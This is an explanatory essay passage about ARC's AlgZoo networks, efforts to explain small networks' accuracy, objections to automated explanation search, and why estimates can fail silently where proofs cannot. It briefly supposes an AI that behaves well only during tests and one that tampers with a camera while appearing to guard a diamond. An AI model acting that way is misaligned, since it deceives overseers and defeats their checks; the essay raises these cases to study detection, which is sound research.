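ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. After each number, the network updates a few ReLU neurons using their previous values and the new number.

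The smallest network has two neurons and ten parameters, and it reads two numbers, x and then y. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, and ARC found whole-number weights with which the network identifies it perfectly. After the network reads x, its neurons hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). After it reads y, they hold ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y). The score for "first" is the first neuron minus the second, which is y − x, and the score for "second" is x − y.

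The trained weights only approximate this. The difference between the two scores has the form ax − by, where a and b are positive and take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four of the regions, knowing which of a and b is larger is enough to show the answer is right. The other two contain the line where the answer should switch, so a and b have to be almost equal there, and they agree to about one part in 2¹¹. This gives an estimated error rate of one in 2π × 2¹¹, or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

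The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing a and b in the first four regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that much selection to produce the network, so it calls the explanation a full understanding.

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Here ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. Its estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the network.

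The approach fails for a network with 432 parameters and 16 neurons that takes lists of ten numbers. This network is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out approximately what five of its neurons compute. One holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others are based on the largest number when one earlier number is left out. These values are enough for the task, because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

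This would count as good progress by the ordinary standards of interpretability. But most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, ARC couldn't match them to neurons in the hand-built network, and nobody has accounted for the errors in the approximations. ARC therefore has no good estimate of the accuracy, and has challenged other researchers to find a method that matches sampling.

In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, one person says they have a tool that calculates the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, which exactly matches a sampled figure. The code is private, and the discussion contains no confirmation from ARC. The exact match is also a reason for caution, because a sampled figure has random error and an independent calculation should differ from it slightly. The two numbers may have come from the same inputs.

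Christiano writes in the same discussion that ARC can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks", and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He presumably means explaining them with the automatic methods ARC wants, since its researchers explained the smallest network by hand.

### Can a program find the explanations?

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very doubtful that a program could find adequate explanations of large networks. He worried mainly about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people do, and an explanation of the model has to take that as given. But a program allowed to take some facts as given might also take "this model behaves well when asked to" as given, and its explanation would then be useless for detecting a model that behaves well only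 during tests. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts the program should be allowed to leave unexplained.

Matolcsi also doubted that the search would look for the right things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects the two. A search that prefers simpler explanations might look for a theory of gravity, which could take far more computation than training the model did. To prevent this, the search would have to look only for what the model has learned, and he wasn't sure that this idea even makes sense.

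A further objection is that explanations that refer to goals can apply to both honest and deceptive behaviour. People explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that competent staff want it there. If an AI system guards a diamond, the similar explanation "the camera shows the diamond because a competent system wants it to" is true whether the system is guarding the diamond honestly or has tampered with the camera.

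ARC had no settled answer to the first two objections in 2025. Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had become much clearer. The plan now separates calculations from data, and ARC expects to explain everything within a calculation. ARC had once considered treating "a queen is worth nine pawns" as an unexplained fact about chess programs, but now thinks the effect of losing a queen should follow from the rules and the weights. Only facts about data from the outside world may be taken as given, and the search should favour simple ones, such as "Obama" following "Barack". The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, so the search should aim for something simpler that implies it.

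The worry about effort also changes, because ARC no longer requires the search to select which behaviours deserve an explanation. The explanation should describe all the structure that training put into the network. The estimator handles unstructured detail, capturing more of it with more computation.

These replies answer the objection about brute facts fairly well for chess or mathematics, where the rules are known. They work less well for language models, which learn from human text. ARC has thought about how to separate facts about the text from the model's own calculations, but has put off working on this until it can explain purely computational cases. In 2025 another ARC researcher conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment can avoid the problem. Christiano also accepts that the new plan looks more ambitious than the old one, since it requires an exhaustive account of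 what a network has learned. ARC doesn't yet have such an account even for the 432-parameter network, which is a purely computational case.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides the agenda into two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a calculation has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so a search for explanations could keep pace with training. He thinks this is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

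### Wrong without warning

Even if ARC succeeds, an estimate doesn't give the assurance that a proof does. In the catastrophe detector example, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose one unusual kind of input triggers all three at once, and the explanation misses this. The true probability is then 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Testing might not reveal the mistake, since 100,000 random runs would find no catastrophe about 90% of the time.

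A proof can't contain this error. If each condition provably holds on at most one input in a million, then all three hold together on at most one input in a million, however they are related. This bound of 10⁻⁶ is much weaker than the estimate, but it remains true when the presumption of independence fails.

A proof's failures are also easier to notice than an estimate's. A proof that can't account for some part of a network gives a loose bound, and a bound such as "accuracy is at least 0%" is obviously useless. But an estimate looks the same whether or not it has missed something. For instance, treating the remainders of the attention table as random would have underestimated their effect, and Gross and colleagues could see this only because they had calculated the exact value.

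Surprise accounting can reveal missing structure in the same way, but only when somebody knows the true behaviour. The circuit's constant output of "true" pointed to missing structure because ARC had observed it. When an event is too rare to observe, developers have no measured probability to compare with their estimate. They have to rely on how thoroughly someone searched for structure, and on how accurate the same method has been for events common enough to measure.
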